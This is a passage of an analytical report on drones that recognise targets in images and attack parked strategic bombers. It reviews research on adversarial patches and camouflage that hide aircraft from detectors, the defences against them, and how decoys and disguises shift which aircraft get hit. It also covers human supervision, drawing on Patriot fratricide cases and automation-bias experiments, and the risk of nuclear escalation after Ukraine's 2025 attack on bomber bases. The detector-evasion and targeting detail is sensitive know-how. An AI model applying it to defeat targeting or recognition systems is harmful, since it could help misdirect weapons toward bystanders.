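The small patch was a tenth as wide as the box around the aircraft, or about five metres on a Tu-95. The large patch was twice as wide, and much of its effect came from its size. One pattern worked on different kinds of aircraft.

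Adhikari and colleagues ran their test entirely digitally and had not put a printed patch on a real aircraft, though they expected a similar effect. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) photographed model aircraft from several angles and distances, and reports that its patches were effective on most of them. Photographing a model on a table is still very different from photographing a bomber on an apron, where glare, dirt and distance all alter the pattern that reaches the camera.

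Most physical tests have used cars, and their results conflict. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues filmed a Jeep from a drone in the Californian desert, mostly from a height of about 120 metres. They tested printed patches against four versions of a detector and found them "entirely ineffective". They warned that they had judged some results by eye, and that sun and dust made the Jeep hard to detect even without a patch.

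*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports a much larger effect. When Woo and Lee pasted patches onto cars in pictures, the detector's mean average precision fell from 56% to 6%, compared with 20% for a random patch. With printed patches, in video taken from heights of 40 to 60 metres, the detector's scores fell to between 20% and 75% of their normal level. Woo and Lee credit their table of printed results to an earlier experiment, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), so it may not be independent evidence. A score at 75% of its normal level would often still be above the detector's threshold.

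Distance could explain part of the disagreement, because a distant camera blurs a pattern's fine detail. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, tested the effect of distance in simulation, using a model that outlines vehicles pixel by pixel. Their pattern hid 69% of the vehicles from a camera 19 to 30 metres up, but only 4% from 50 to 63 metres. It worked best from directly overhead and not at all when the camera was angled more than 60 degrees from the vertical. A low-flying drone first sees an apron at such an angle. A larger pattern on a bomber might work from further away.

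Shrestha and colleagues also tested ordinary detectors and found almost no effect. The patterns hid at most 7% of the vehicles, and any object of that size on the roof would have produced between half and nine-tenths of that effect. They then printed a pattern and photographed it on two toy-sized metal vehicles. It never hid the vehicle in the 21 pairs of pictures taken from heights within the simulated range. With so few pairs, the true success rate could still be as high as 13%, so the result is consistent with the 12% they had found in simulation.

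Researchers usually design a patch with full access to the detector they are attacking. An air force trying to hide a bomber rarely has the enemy's software, although it may recover some from wreckage. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tested patches on the hulls of uncrewed boats. Patches designed with full access caused misses in 18% and 23% of images with two detectors. With a different kind of detector that was not used in the design, they caused misses in 5 to 8% of images. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports more promising results for disguises against unfamiliar detectors, as well as success in the physical world, but its method does not model a vehicle's three-dimensional shape or changes in viewing angle.

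None of the boat patches made a detector label the boat as something harmless. Making a detector overlook an object therefore seems easier than making it report a chosen false type, at least with these patches. For now, tyres look more practical than computed patterns because they are cheap and their owner doesn't need to know anything about the detector.

### How well the defences hold

Developers can alter the training pictures so that a detector learns to recognise objects that are partly covered. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, did this for cars seen from above and then tested the detector on cars with printed patches on their roofs. The figures are the average confidence scores, and a detector typically needs 0.5 to report a car:

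| Test | No defence | Ordinary retraining | Training on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Printed patch | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| No patch, motion blur | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Printed patch, motion blur | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

The defence restored most of the lost confidence, but in blurred pictures it lowered the detector's confidence on cars without patches by almost a third. Pictures from a drone diving at an aircraft would often be blurred.

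The defence was also weaker when Wang and colleagues designed new digital patches specifically to defeat their own detector. In the main test, the detector's average confidence fell to 0.62, and the most successful variation of the attack lowered it to 0.48, just below the usual threshold. Other defences did worse, averaging between 0.14 and 0.30. One of them tries to find and cover patches, but in a sample picture it found only one of two, and the detector still missed the car with the covered patch.

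This kind of training needs examples of the disguises a detector will encounter, and real ones are scarce. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) collected 303 pictures of camouflaged military vehicles from the web as a test set. The pictures covered only seven of the project's 15 vehicle types, and most were ground-level close-ups. The project therefore uses image-editing software to make detectors more robust. Software can just as easily produce pictures of bombers covered with tyres, but only if someone anticipates that disguise.

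A second type of sensor should expose some disguises. An aircraft painted on the ground lacks the metal edges and corners that reflect radar. A heat camera may also distinguish it from a real aircraft, especially one whose engines ran recently, but a bomber parked for two days has cold engines. None of the car and aircraft experiments above gave the detector a second sensor, so these claims are based on physics rather than test results.

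Adding sensors doesn't protect against every deception. If a weapon attacks only when its camera and heat sensor agree, a decoy has to fool both, but a real bomber is safe if its disguise fools either one. If the weapon attacks when either sensor detects a bomber, bombers are harder to hide but decoys are more effective.

Taking more images helps only if they differ, because a patch or snow on the wing appears in every frame. An image from another angle might help, since the simulated patterns quickly stopped working as the view moved away from vertical. The boat study proposes checking whether an object moves like the type it appears to be, but a parked aircraft doesn't move. Before launch, planners can instead compare satellite pictures taken over several weeks and mark any "aircraft" that never leaves its place.

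### Where a deceived weapon goes next

A weapon is wasted if it dives at a painting of an aircraft on empty concrete, but one that fails to recognise real bombers is more dangerous to others because it may go on searching.

In the earlier example, a base has 100 aircraft, ten of them Tu-95s, and the detector has 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. Suppose each drone attacks an object picked at random from those its detector reports. The owner can add ten painted silhouettes, half of which pass as Tu-95s, or disguise the bombers so that recall falls to 20%. Both effects are invented for illustration.

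| Deception | Tu-95s reported | Silhouettes reported | Other aircraft reported | Chance that a drone attacks another aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 32% |
| Silhouettes | 9.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 24% |
| Disguised bombers | 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 69% |
| Both | 2 | 5 | 4.5 | 39% |

The silhouettes make the other aircraft slightly safer because some drones attack the silhouettes instead. The disguise more than doubles the danger to those aircraft. The detector mistakes them for Tu-95s no more often than before, but drones that would have hit bombers now attack the misidentified aircraft. An attacker who knows about the disguise may increase this danger by lowering the detector's threshold to find more bombers.

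A drone would be more likely to attack the wrong aircraft if its rule were to attack whichever one had the highest score, however low. A rule that ends the search early, for instance when the drone finds fewer Tu-95s than planners expected, would reduce that danger. Decoys are generally lawful, but placing one beside a passenger terminal would draw weapons towards civilians.

There seems to be no documented case of a decoy or disguise causing an image-recognising weapon to hit a bystander's aircraft. This is only mildly reassuring, because few such weapons, if any, have attacked airfields, and investigators could rarely tell from wreckage whether the detector had made an ordinary mistake or an opponent had caused it.

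Something similar has happened at sea with missiles that homed on radar echoes. On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine Exocets flew towards a group of British ships. The frigate HMS Ambuscade fired chaff, a cloud of metal-coated fibres that can look like a ship on radar. By the usual account, the chaff drew the missiles away from the frigate, and they then locked on to the Atlantic Conveyor, a merchant ship that Britain had requisitioned and that had no chaff of its own. Twelve men died on the ship, which was carrying military helicopters and so was not neutral.

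## Would a person supervising the weapon catch the mistake?

A supervisor can prevent harm by noticing that the weapon has mistaken a transport for a bomber and calling off the attack. To do that, the supervisor needs a working link to the weapon, enough time, information that doesn't come from the detector, and the authority to stop the attack, and may lack any of these even while watching the screen.

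If the link fails or the supervisor hesitates, a propose-and-approve weapon does not attack, but a supervised search-and-attack weapon attacks as if someone had approved it.

### How many seconds are left

Suppose a drone's detector first labels an aircraft as a Tu-95 from 150 metres away. The video reaches the supervisor half a second late, a command to stop takes another half second to arrive, and the drone needs one second to turn aside. At 20 metres a second, the drone would hit the aircraft in 7.5 seconds. The delays and the turn take up 2 of those seconds, leaving the supervisor 5.5 seconds to look, decide and press a button.

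The table repeats the calculation for other speeds and for a link with a two-second delay each way. All the figures are assumptions for illustration.

| Drone's speed | Time to impact | Left for the person, half-second delays | Left for the person, two-second delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 15 s | 13 s | 10 s |
| 20 m/s | 7.5 s | 5.5 s | 2.5 s |
| 40 m/s | 3.75 s | 1.75 s | None |

If the supervisor needs three seconds to check a label and react, there is enough time on either link when the drone flies at 10 metres a second. At 20 metres a second there is enough time only on the faster link, and at 40 there is too little on both. If several drones arrive together at 10 metres a second, one person on the faster link could check four in turn but not a fifth.

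A drone that labels the aircraft from further away gives the supervisor more time, but the aircraft appears smaller in the image they have to judge. The drone could also circle until someone approves the attack, if it keeps its link to the supervisor and survives the base's defences.

### What the supervisor can see

Even with enough time, a supervisor may have little evidence for judging whether the detector is wrong. The supervisor sees the same drone video the detector used, often with a box and a label already drawn on it. If snow hides the edge of a wing from the detector, the supervisor can't see that edge either.

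In the earlier example of a base with 100 aircraft, ten of them Tu-95s, the detector reported on average 9.5 Tu-95s and 4.5 other aircraft. Suppose a supervisor checks each report and wrongly rejects a tenth of the real Tu-95s. The benefit of the check then depends on how many of the false alarms the supervisor accepts:

| What the supervisor does | Tu-95s approved | Other aircraft approved | Share of approvals wrong |
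|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 9.5 | 4.5 | 32% |
| Accepts half of the false alarms | 8.6 | 2.3 | 21% |
| Accepts a tenth of the false alarms | 8.6 | 0.5 | 5% |

A supervisor who has only the drone's video and finds the same look-alikes confusing might be in the middle row. To be in the last row, a supervisor would probably need a recent satellite picture, a record of which aircraft landed that day, or long training in telling the types apart.

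### An experiment with aircraft and machine advice

People may also accept a machine's answer when they should question it, which psychologists call automation bias. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the experiment closest to this subject. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They had to judge by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail.

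After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant did ten test rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to answer and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, a "team member" then recommended an answer. The instructions described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep their answer or change it. In the control rounds, they got no advice and couldn't change their answer.

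Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice, and did so more often when the round was harder or the adviser was described as well tested. The human analyst was more persuasive than the AI when both were described as well tested, but less persuasive when both were described as still being tested. Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

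Horowitz and Kahn also combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it into one index of experience. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25% and fell to 16% at the top. They attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI and think they understand it, but don't yet know its limits. The differences are small, though, and the figure for the top of the index rests on few people, since only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

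Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would have averaged 2.5, and relying on advice is reasonable for someone who can barely do the task. So we learn more from the experiment about how novices respond to advice than about how often a trained supervisor would miss a detector's mistake.

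In one respect, the study may make people look more independent than they would be at work. Participants gave an answer before they saw the advice, but someone watching a drone's video may see the label "Tu-95" before forming any opinion.

### The same test at West Point

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compares them with 702 civilians from the original study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to check the AI's advice, the cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%.

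Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right, so nobody could have made this error. In rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still being tested, whether the adviser was a human or an AI.

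Military training may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove it. The cadets got 77% of practice rounds right and the civilians 52%, although adjusting for practice scores didn't remove the difference. The cadets also took the test three years after the civilians.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. This would matter for supervision, but the figure is probably much too high. The number of rounds in the analysis matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in about half of those, so a 45% rate would mean that people rejected about nine-tenths of the correct advice they got. More likely, the count includes people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change.

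Neither experiment tested what happens after hours of watching or a long run of correct labels. In a 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A better detector could therefore make its supervisor less likely to notice its remaining mistakes.

### The Tornado

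The best-documented failures of supervision in combat involve the Patriot, an American air defence missile system. Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent the object an automatic radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

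The symbol was wrong because the computer's criteria were too broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and a Tornado starting its descent matched them. The aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit didn't show. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted IFF mode, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery's equipment.

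The crew had the authority to hold fire and some time to think, but almost no independent information. The missing IFF reply seemed to confirm the symbol, but the computer had already used it to classify the object. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Ministry of Defence thought a better picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft.

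It also found that Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures.

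### The F/A-18

Commanders added a human check in response to the loss of the Tornado, and that check contributed to the next shootdown. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this happened. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, led the Army's review of Patriot crews after the war.

In automatic mode, a Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. After the Tornado, units left the system in that mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look and made the launchers ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.

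The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it neared the place where the ballistic missile should have been. It found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley doubts that the crew knew for certain what they had hit.

*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that the military investigation traced the shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at headquarters for not terminating the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this was unfair. He believed the board was judging with hindsight and that the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army had trained them to do.

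### What the Pentagon's advisers concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, looked at both cases. It found that IFF had "performed very poorly" and that air defence units shared too little information. It also thought a largely automatic system, with operators trained to trust the software, was a poor match for this war. Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 sorties per missile. Even a very low error rate was enough to produce false alarms, as with a few bombers among many other aircraft. According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, two of Patriot's eleven engagements (18%) were against friendly aircraft.

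The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley agrees that the Army relied too heavily on automation, but he has less faith that supervision would solve the problem. People are bad at staying alert for hours while nothing happens and then taking over within seconds. A general who asked him for help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in 1992. He argues that a system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever its official mode.

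He criticized the automatic mode for giving operators few points at which they could influence an engagement. This suggests that adding such points, and training operators to use them, would help more than having another person watch the screen.

### What carries over to parked aircraft

A Patriot crew that hesitates may die if the symbol on its screen correctly marks an incoming missile. An air force attacking parked bombers seldom faces that danger, and it usually has hours before launch to compare satellite pictures and decide whether the target is worth hitting. A parked Tu-95 may take off in the meantime, but missing the chance to destroy it is less serious than failing to stop an incoming missile.

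After launch, however, the drone's supervisor in the timing example had between zero and 13 seconds to catch a mistake, whereas the Patriot crew had about a minute. IFF wouldn't help the supervisor, because a parked aircraft with its systems off doesn't reply, whoever owns it.

Some of the causes could easily recur. The criteria a detector learns for recognizing a Tu-95 may be too broad, as the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were. A supervisor may confirm a label using the same evidence that produced it. A drone may search an apron that the bombers have left, just as the interceptor that hit the F/A-18 was searching for a target that wasn't there. An order such as "get ready" can start an attack if the person giving it has forgotten which mode the weapon is in.

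### How fast people reviewed targets in the Iran war

The 2026 war with Iran is the largest recent case of people approving targets with AI assistance. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, written by a US Air Force officer, reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The head of US Central Command said AI had helped cut processes from hours or days to seconds.

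One thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that doesn't mean anyone approved a target in 86 seconds. Many people can work at once, and planners may have prepared some targets long before the war. If checking each target took one analyst half an hour, 63 analysts working eight hours each could have checked all 1,000. The "seconds" are also ambiguous, because software can gather information in seconds without changing how long human review takes.

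To judge the review, outsiders would need to know how long people spent on each recommendation, how many they rejected, and what they could see besides the software's answer. None of this seems to be public. Early claims about review times can also be wrong. Kahn and colleagues think initial reports about Lavender, an Israeli targeting program used in Gaza, were probably wrong that operators had only seconds to decide.

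The officer concludes that analysts must know when to question the machine. That is sensible, but the pace of the strikes is not evidence of whether they did.

### Maven in Somalia and Syria

Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, published the first attempt to measure the effect on civilians on 18 November 2026. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) compared US strikes in Somalia before and after Project Maven's algorithms arrived there in December 2017. He found that civilian harm increased and saw no evidence that the AI had reduced it.

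The study can't establish that Maven caused the increase, because the number of strikes that used its algorithms is still classified. Other changes at about the same time could have increased the harm even without Maven. In 2017, for example, the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. The study also doesn't rule out that Maven prevented some deaths while other changes caused more. But it is evidence against any simple claim that adding computer vision, with people still approving the strikes, makes a campaign safer for civilians.

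Maven's early detections in Somalia were often wrong, but how many of the errors its users caught is unknown.

Shabibi also describes a 2019 strike in Syria, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never published the results of a second review.

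If his account is right, the software correctly found a vehicle, and a person then made the fatal mistake about who was in it. Someone who only checked the label would have approved the attack, and would also approve an attack on a C-130 delivering aid.

### The case for leaving people out of the last seconds

Some critics of close supervision point out that people can overrule a machine when it is right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. In the 2003 war, Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft, and in a reverse case a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

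People also add delay. Hawley himself supports a high level of automation against a mass attack by ballistic missiles, because operators who tried to approve every shot would be overwhelmed. Patriot's automation had successes in 2003, when none of the nine ballistic missiles it engaged caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. An attack on parked aircraft is rarely as urgent as stopping a mass missile attack.

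The case for human control is stronger before launch, when a person can choose where the weapon may search, for how long and for what. Suppose a commander confines the drone to one apron with ten Tu-95s and two other aircraft, instead of letting it search the whole base. On average, the same detector would report 9.5 of the Tu-95s and mistake 0.1 of the other aircraft for Tu-95s, so only about 1% of its reports would be wrong, compared with 32% for the whole base. To match that by checking reports from the whole base, a supervisor would have to reject about 98% of the false alarms without rejecting any real Tu-95s.

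The commander can also base the choice on information that the drone doesn't have, such as who owns the aircraft and whether civilians use that apron. The choice still stands if the link fails afterwards.

Approving an area for attack relies on the same aircraft still being parked there. If eight of the ten bombers leave and eight transports take their places, 21% of the drone's reports are wrong. If all ten have left, a drone without a communications link cannot receive that information. Approving an area can therefore be stricter control than watching the final dive, provided the area is small, the picture is recent and the permission to attack expires before the aircraft are likely to have moved.

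## Could an attack on parked bombers lead to nuclear escalation?

A strike on a parked bomber may also be a strike on a country's nuclear forces, whether a pilot or a detector selects the aircraft. Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025 gives some evidence of how dangerous that is, but much less evidence of how much danger autonomy would add, because people probably chose the targets.

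### Bombers with two jobs

The Tu-95 is dual-capable, meaning it can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. Ukraine therefore can't destroy the Tu-95s that attack its cities without also destroying part of Russia's nuclear force.

James Acton, a nuclear policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, calls this kind of overlap "entanglement". *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) is mainly about the satellites, radars and communications that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An enemy that attacked them to win a conventional war might unintentionally weaken the other side's control of its nuclear weapons.

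*Escalation through Entanglement* describes three ways a conventional attack could start a nuclear war that neither side wanted. In a crisis, a state that fears losing its nuclear forces may use them early (crisis instability). It may mistake a conventional attack on its warning radars for the start of a nuclear attack (misinterpreted warning). Or it may decide to act before it loses the sensors and communications it would need to limit the damage from a nuclear war (the damage-limitation window). An attack on bombers alone would mostly create a risk of crisis instability, because bombers don't provide warning of an attack.

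In *Entanglement*, the Russian specialists Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov argued that even a local non-nuclear conflict might escalate rapidly and unintentionally into global nuclear war. In their view, politicians and officers underestimate this danger because they assume any escalation would be deliberate.

### What Russia's doctrine covers

President Putin approved the current version of Russia's nuclear doctrine in November 2024. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) lists five conditions that make the use of nuclear weapons possible. Three of them could bear on a drone attack:

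- An adversary acts against critically important state or military infrastructure, "the disablement of which would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces".
- Conventional aggression creates a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus.
- Russia receives reliable data that aircraft, missiles or drones have taken off in large numbers and crossed its border.

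Russia's nuclear doctrine now has looser wording on conventional aggression. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*, the 2020 version allowed a nuclear response to such aggression only if it threatened "the very existence of the state".

Analysts disagree about whether the June 2025 attack met the infrastructure condition. CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*, written within days of the attack, concludes that it did. Pavel Podvig, who directs a research project on Russia's nuclear forces, disagreed in an interview for Meduza's *Untangling Operation 'Spiderweb'* (2025). He said the attack did not endanger Russia's ability to retaliate, because bombers play "at best a supporting role" in retaliation.

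Podvig's reading fits the text better. To meet the condition, an attack must damage something important whose loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear response, but Russia could still have retaliated with its missiles and submarines. The border condition didn't apply literally either, since the drones took off inside Russia. A large force of long-range drones launched from abroad would come closer to meeting it.

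Russia's response can't be predicted with certainty from its doctrine, which allows nuclear use when one of its conditions is met but doesn't require it. The president makes the decision, and one of the doctrine's stated principles is to keep adversaries uncertain about the scale, time and place of nuclear use.

Another clause treats aggression by a non-nuclear state "with the participation or support of a nuclear state" as a joint attack by both. Russia could therefore hold the United States or Britain responsible for a Ukrainian strike if it believed they had supplied the weapon, the satellite pictures or the software.

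### The fear of losing forces on the ground

If an enemy could destroy a country's bombers on the ground, that country may be tempted to use them first. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), written for the American research organisation RAND. He compared it to an armed homeowner and an armed burglar surprising each other. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot for fear that the other will, and each knows that the other has the same fear.

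Schelling asked whether such fears would reinforce each other if both sides were rational. In his model, each side scores 1 if nobody attacks and 0 if both attack at once. A side that attacks by surprise scores *h*, and its victim scores −*h*. As long as *h* is below 1, both sides prefer peace.

There is also a chance *p* that the other side attacks even though it shouldn't. Its leaders may be irrational or secretly prefer war, or, as Schelling put it, "somebody will make a mistake and inadvertently send off the attacking force". For a side that makes no such mistakes itself, the expected scores are:

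waiting: (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−*h*)

attacking: (1 − *p*) × *h* + *p* × 0

Waiting is better as long as *p* is less than 1 − *h*. In Schelling's example, *h* is 0.5. If *p* is 0.2, waiting scores 0.7 and attacking scores 0.4, so a rational side waits. If *p* is 0.6, waiting scores 0.1 and attacking scores 0.2, so it attacks. The other side can make the same calculation and attacks too.

Below the limit, rational players on both sides wait, and the only danger is the original chance of an unwanted attack. Above it, war is certain. Their fears therefore don't build up gradually. Schelling found that a gradual spiral, in which one side's fear makes it more likely to shoot and this frightens the other, needs players who act from nerves rather than calculation.

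The limit depends on how much a surprise attack would achieve. If it would destroy almost everything the other side could retaliate with, *h* might be 0.9, and a rational side would attack once *p* exceeded 0.1. Submarines at sea, strong shelters and good warning all lower *h*. Schelling concluded that a state can gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. By the same logic, the United States is safer if nobody can destroy Russia's nuclear forces on the ground by surprise.

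This model has little relevance to Russia and Ukraine, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and Russia therefore had no Ukrainian nuclear strike to preempt. It would be relevant if Russia believed an attack on its bombers was the start of an American attack, or if two nuclear powers could each destroy much of the other's force with drones.

### How Russia reacted

Russia did not use nuclear weapons after the attack, and in early June CSIS found no public sign that Russia had changed its nuclear posture. Russia's defence ministry called the attack terrorism. On 4 June Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov urged the United States and Britain to "react in such a way as to stop further escalation", and the foreign ministry's spokesperson alleged that the West had supported the attack.

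The same day, Presidents Trump and Putin spoke by phone for about 75 minutes. Trump wrote afterwards that they had discussed the attack on the aircraft and Putin had told him Russia would respond. Russia struck Ukraine heavily with missiles and drones in the night before 6 June, and Ukraine's air force said a Tu-160 had taken part.

It is hard to tell how much of that bombardment was retaliation. Russia had launched 472 drones the night before Ukraine's attack, its largest wave until then, and more than 1,000 drones and missiles over the previous weekend. It would probably have kept bombing Ukraine heavily in any case.

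Some Russian commentators wanted a stronger response. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Caught in the Spider's Web*, the military blog Dva Majora called the attack a reason to begin nuclear strikes on Ukraine, arguing that other countries would otherwise think they could attack the bombers without consequences. The Russian leadership evidently didn't accept that argument.

The Insider, a Russian investigative news site, reports that Russia moved most of its remaining bombers to bases in the Far East, and that they have to fly up to 10,000 extra kilometres on each mission against Ukraine. One former intelligence analyst cautioned at the time that the first moves might have been routine.

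CSIS compares this reaction with earlier ones and finds that Russia responds more forcefully when it sees a Western hand in an attack:

| Ukrainian attack | Western support | Russian response |
|---|---|---|
| Tu-22M3 bombers, July and August 2023 | None apparent | Ordinary defence ministry statements |
| Nuclear early-warning radars, May 2024 | Russia blamed the United States | Warning of an "asymmetrical" response |
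| Conventional targets, November 2024 | Western missiles | Launch of a dual-capable ballistic missile at Ukraine |
| Bomber bases, June 2025 | Russia alleged it | Promise to respond, conventional strikes |

Only four rows support this pattern, and they differ in target as well as in the degree of Western help. The attacks on warning radars might have worried Russia more than those on bombers even if it had blamed only Ukraine, because losing the radars could leave it unable to detect a nuclear attack.

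Starchak (2025) goes further in *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*. He argues that attacks like this no longer carry the risk of nuclear retaliation within a local conventional war, because Russia has used its bombers as conventional weapons for years.

The record of past attacks alone can't show that the risk of nuclear escalation is low. Ukraine hit Russian bombers in 2022, twice in 2023, in June 2025 and twice in 2026, and no nuclear use followed. If the risk was the same each time, those six attacks are still consistent with a risk as high as 39% per attack, at the 95% confidence level. The real risk was surely far lower, because Russia could still retaliate and had little to gain from nuclear use.

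Ukraine may also have reduced the risk by choosing its targets carefully. Podvig noted that it seemed to have attacked only the bombers used against Ukraine and spared the Tu-160s, because Russia had reportedly not used them in the war. Open-source analysts had counted seven Tu-160s at Belaya the day before the attack. If Podvig is right, the pilots' choice between neighbouring aircraft was part of the message to Moscow. The evidence is mixed, though, because the SSU's early claims of damage reportedly included Tu-160s.

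### Did a treaty keep the bombers in the open?

Soon after the attack, a claim spread that a nuclear treaty required Russia to leave its bombers where satellites could see them. Michael Flynn, Trump's national security adviser for a few weeks in 2017, wrote that the bombers "HAVE to be out in full view due to nuclear treaty obligations", according to Asianet Newsable. bne IntelliNews' *START missile treaty exposed Russia's nuclear bombers to Ukrainian drone attack* (2025) repeated the claim as fact.

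New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010 to limit their long-range nuclear forces, did not require bombers to be parked in the open. Article X, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), bans concealment that would impede verification by satellites and other national means, but exempts "the use of environmental shelters for strategic offensive arms". Podvig confirmed that such shelters include hangars. A country had to display a bomber in the open only when it wanted credit for having scrapped it.

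The claim probably arose from the treaty's real ban on concealment. Starchak adds that shelters must not prevent the other side from checking the number of aircraft. But even that restriction had little practical force in June 2025, because Russia had suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023.

Russia had other reasons for leaving the bombers outside. According to Starchak, its planners assumed that nobody would dare attack part of the nuclear force. They also worried that hangars would delay take-off and tie the bombers to a few bases. The defence industry was also slow to act, even after a political decision. The defence minister promised shelters in July 2024. A few days before the attack, officials showed him a model of one for the Tu-160, a half-open fabric structure that would not have stopped a drone.

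Russia built shelters quickly at other airbases. The Moscow Times' *Russia Builds Protective Bunkers at Airbases After Ukraine's Spider's Web Drone Strikes* (2025) reports that satellite pictures from July showed 22 concrete or earth-covered shelters at Khalino in the Kursk region, and new ones going up within days at Saki in Crimea. Those bases mainly serve aircraft much smaller than a Tu-95, so the construction shows that Russia acted urgently, but not that it can shelter its bombers.

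New START expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the United States and Russia had already used. As NTI's *New START Fact Sheet* (2021) had warned, expiry left no binding limits on the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. Shortly afterwards, the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* described a reported plan to keep observing the treaty's main limits, though neither president had yet agreed to it. An informal promise to observe those limits would not by itself restore inspections or the ban on concealment.

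Until it ended, the treaty also required nuclear and non-nuclear versions of the same bomber type to be distinguishable, and it barred the parties from basing nuclear and non-nuclear heavy bombers together unless both agreed. These rules were meant to help inspectors, but they also gave an attacker some chance of telling which bombers, or at least which bases, had a nuclear role. Russia and the United States are now free to base the two kinds of bomber together.

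### The airframe does not show the job

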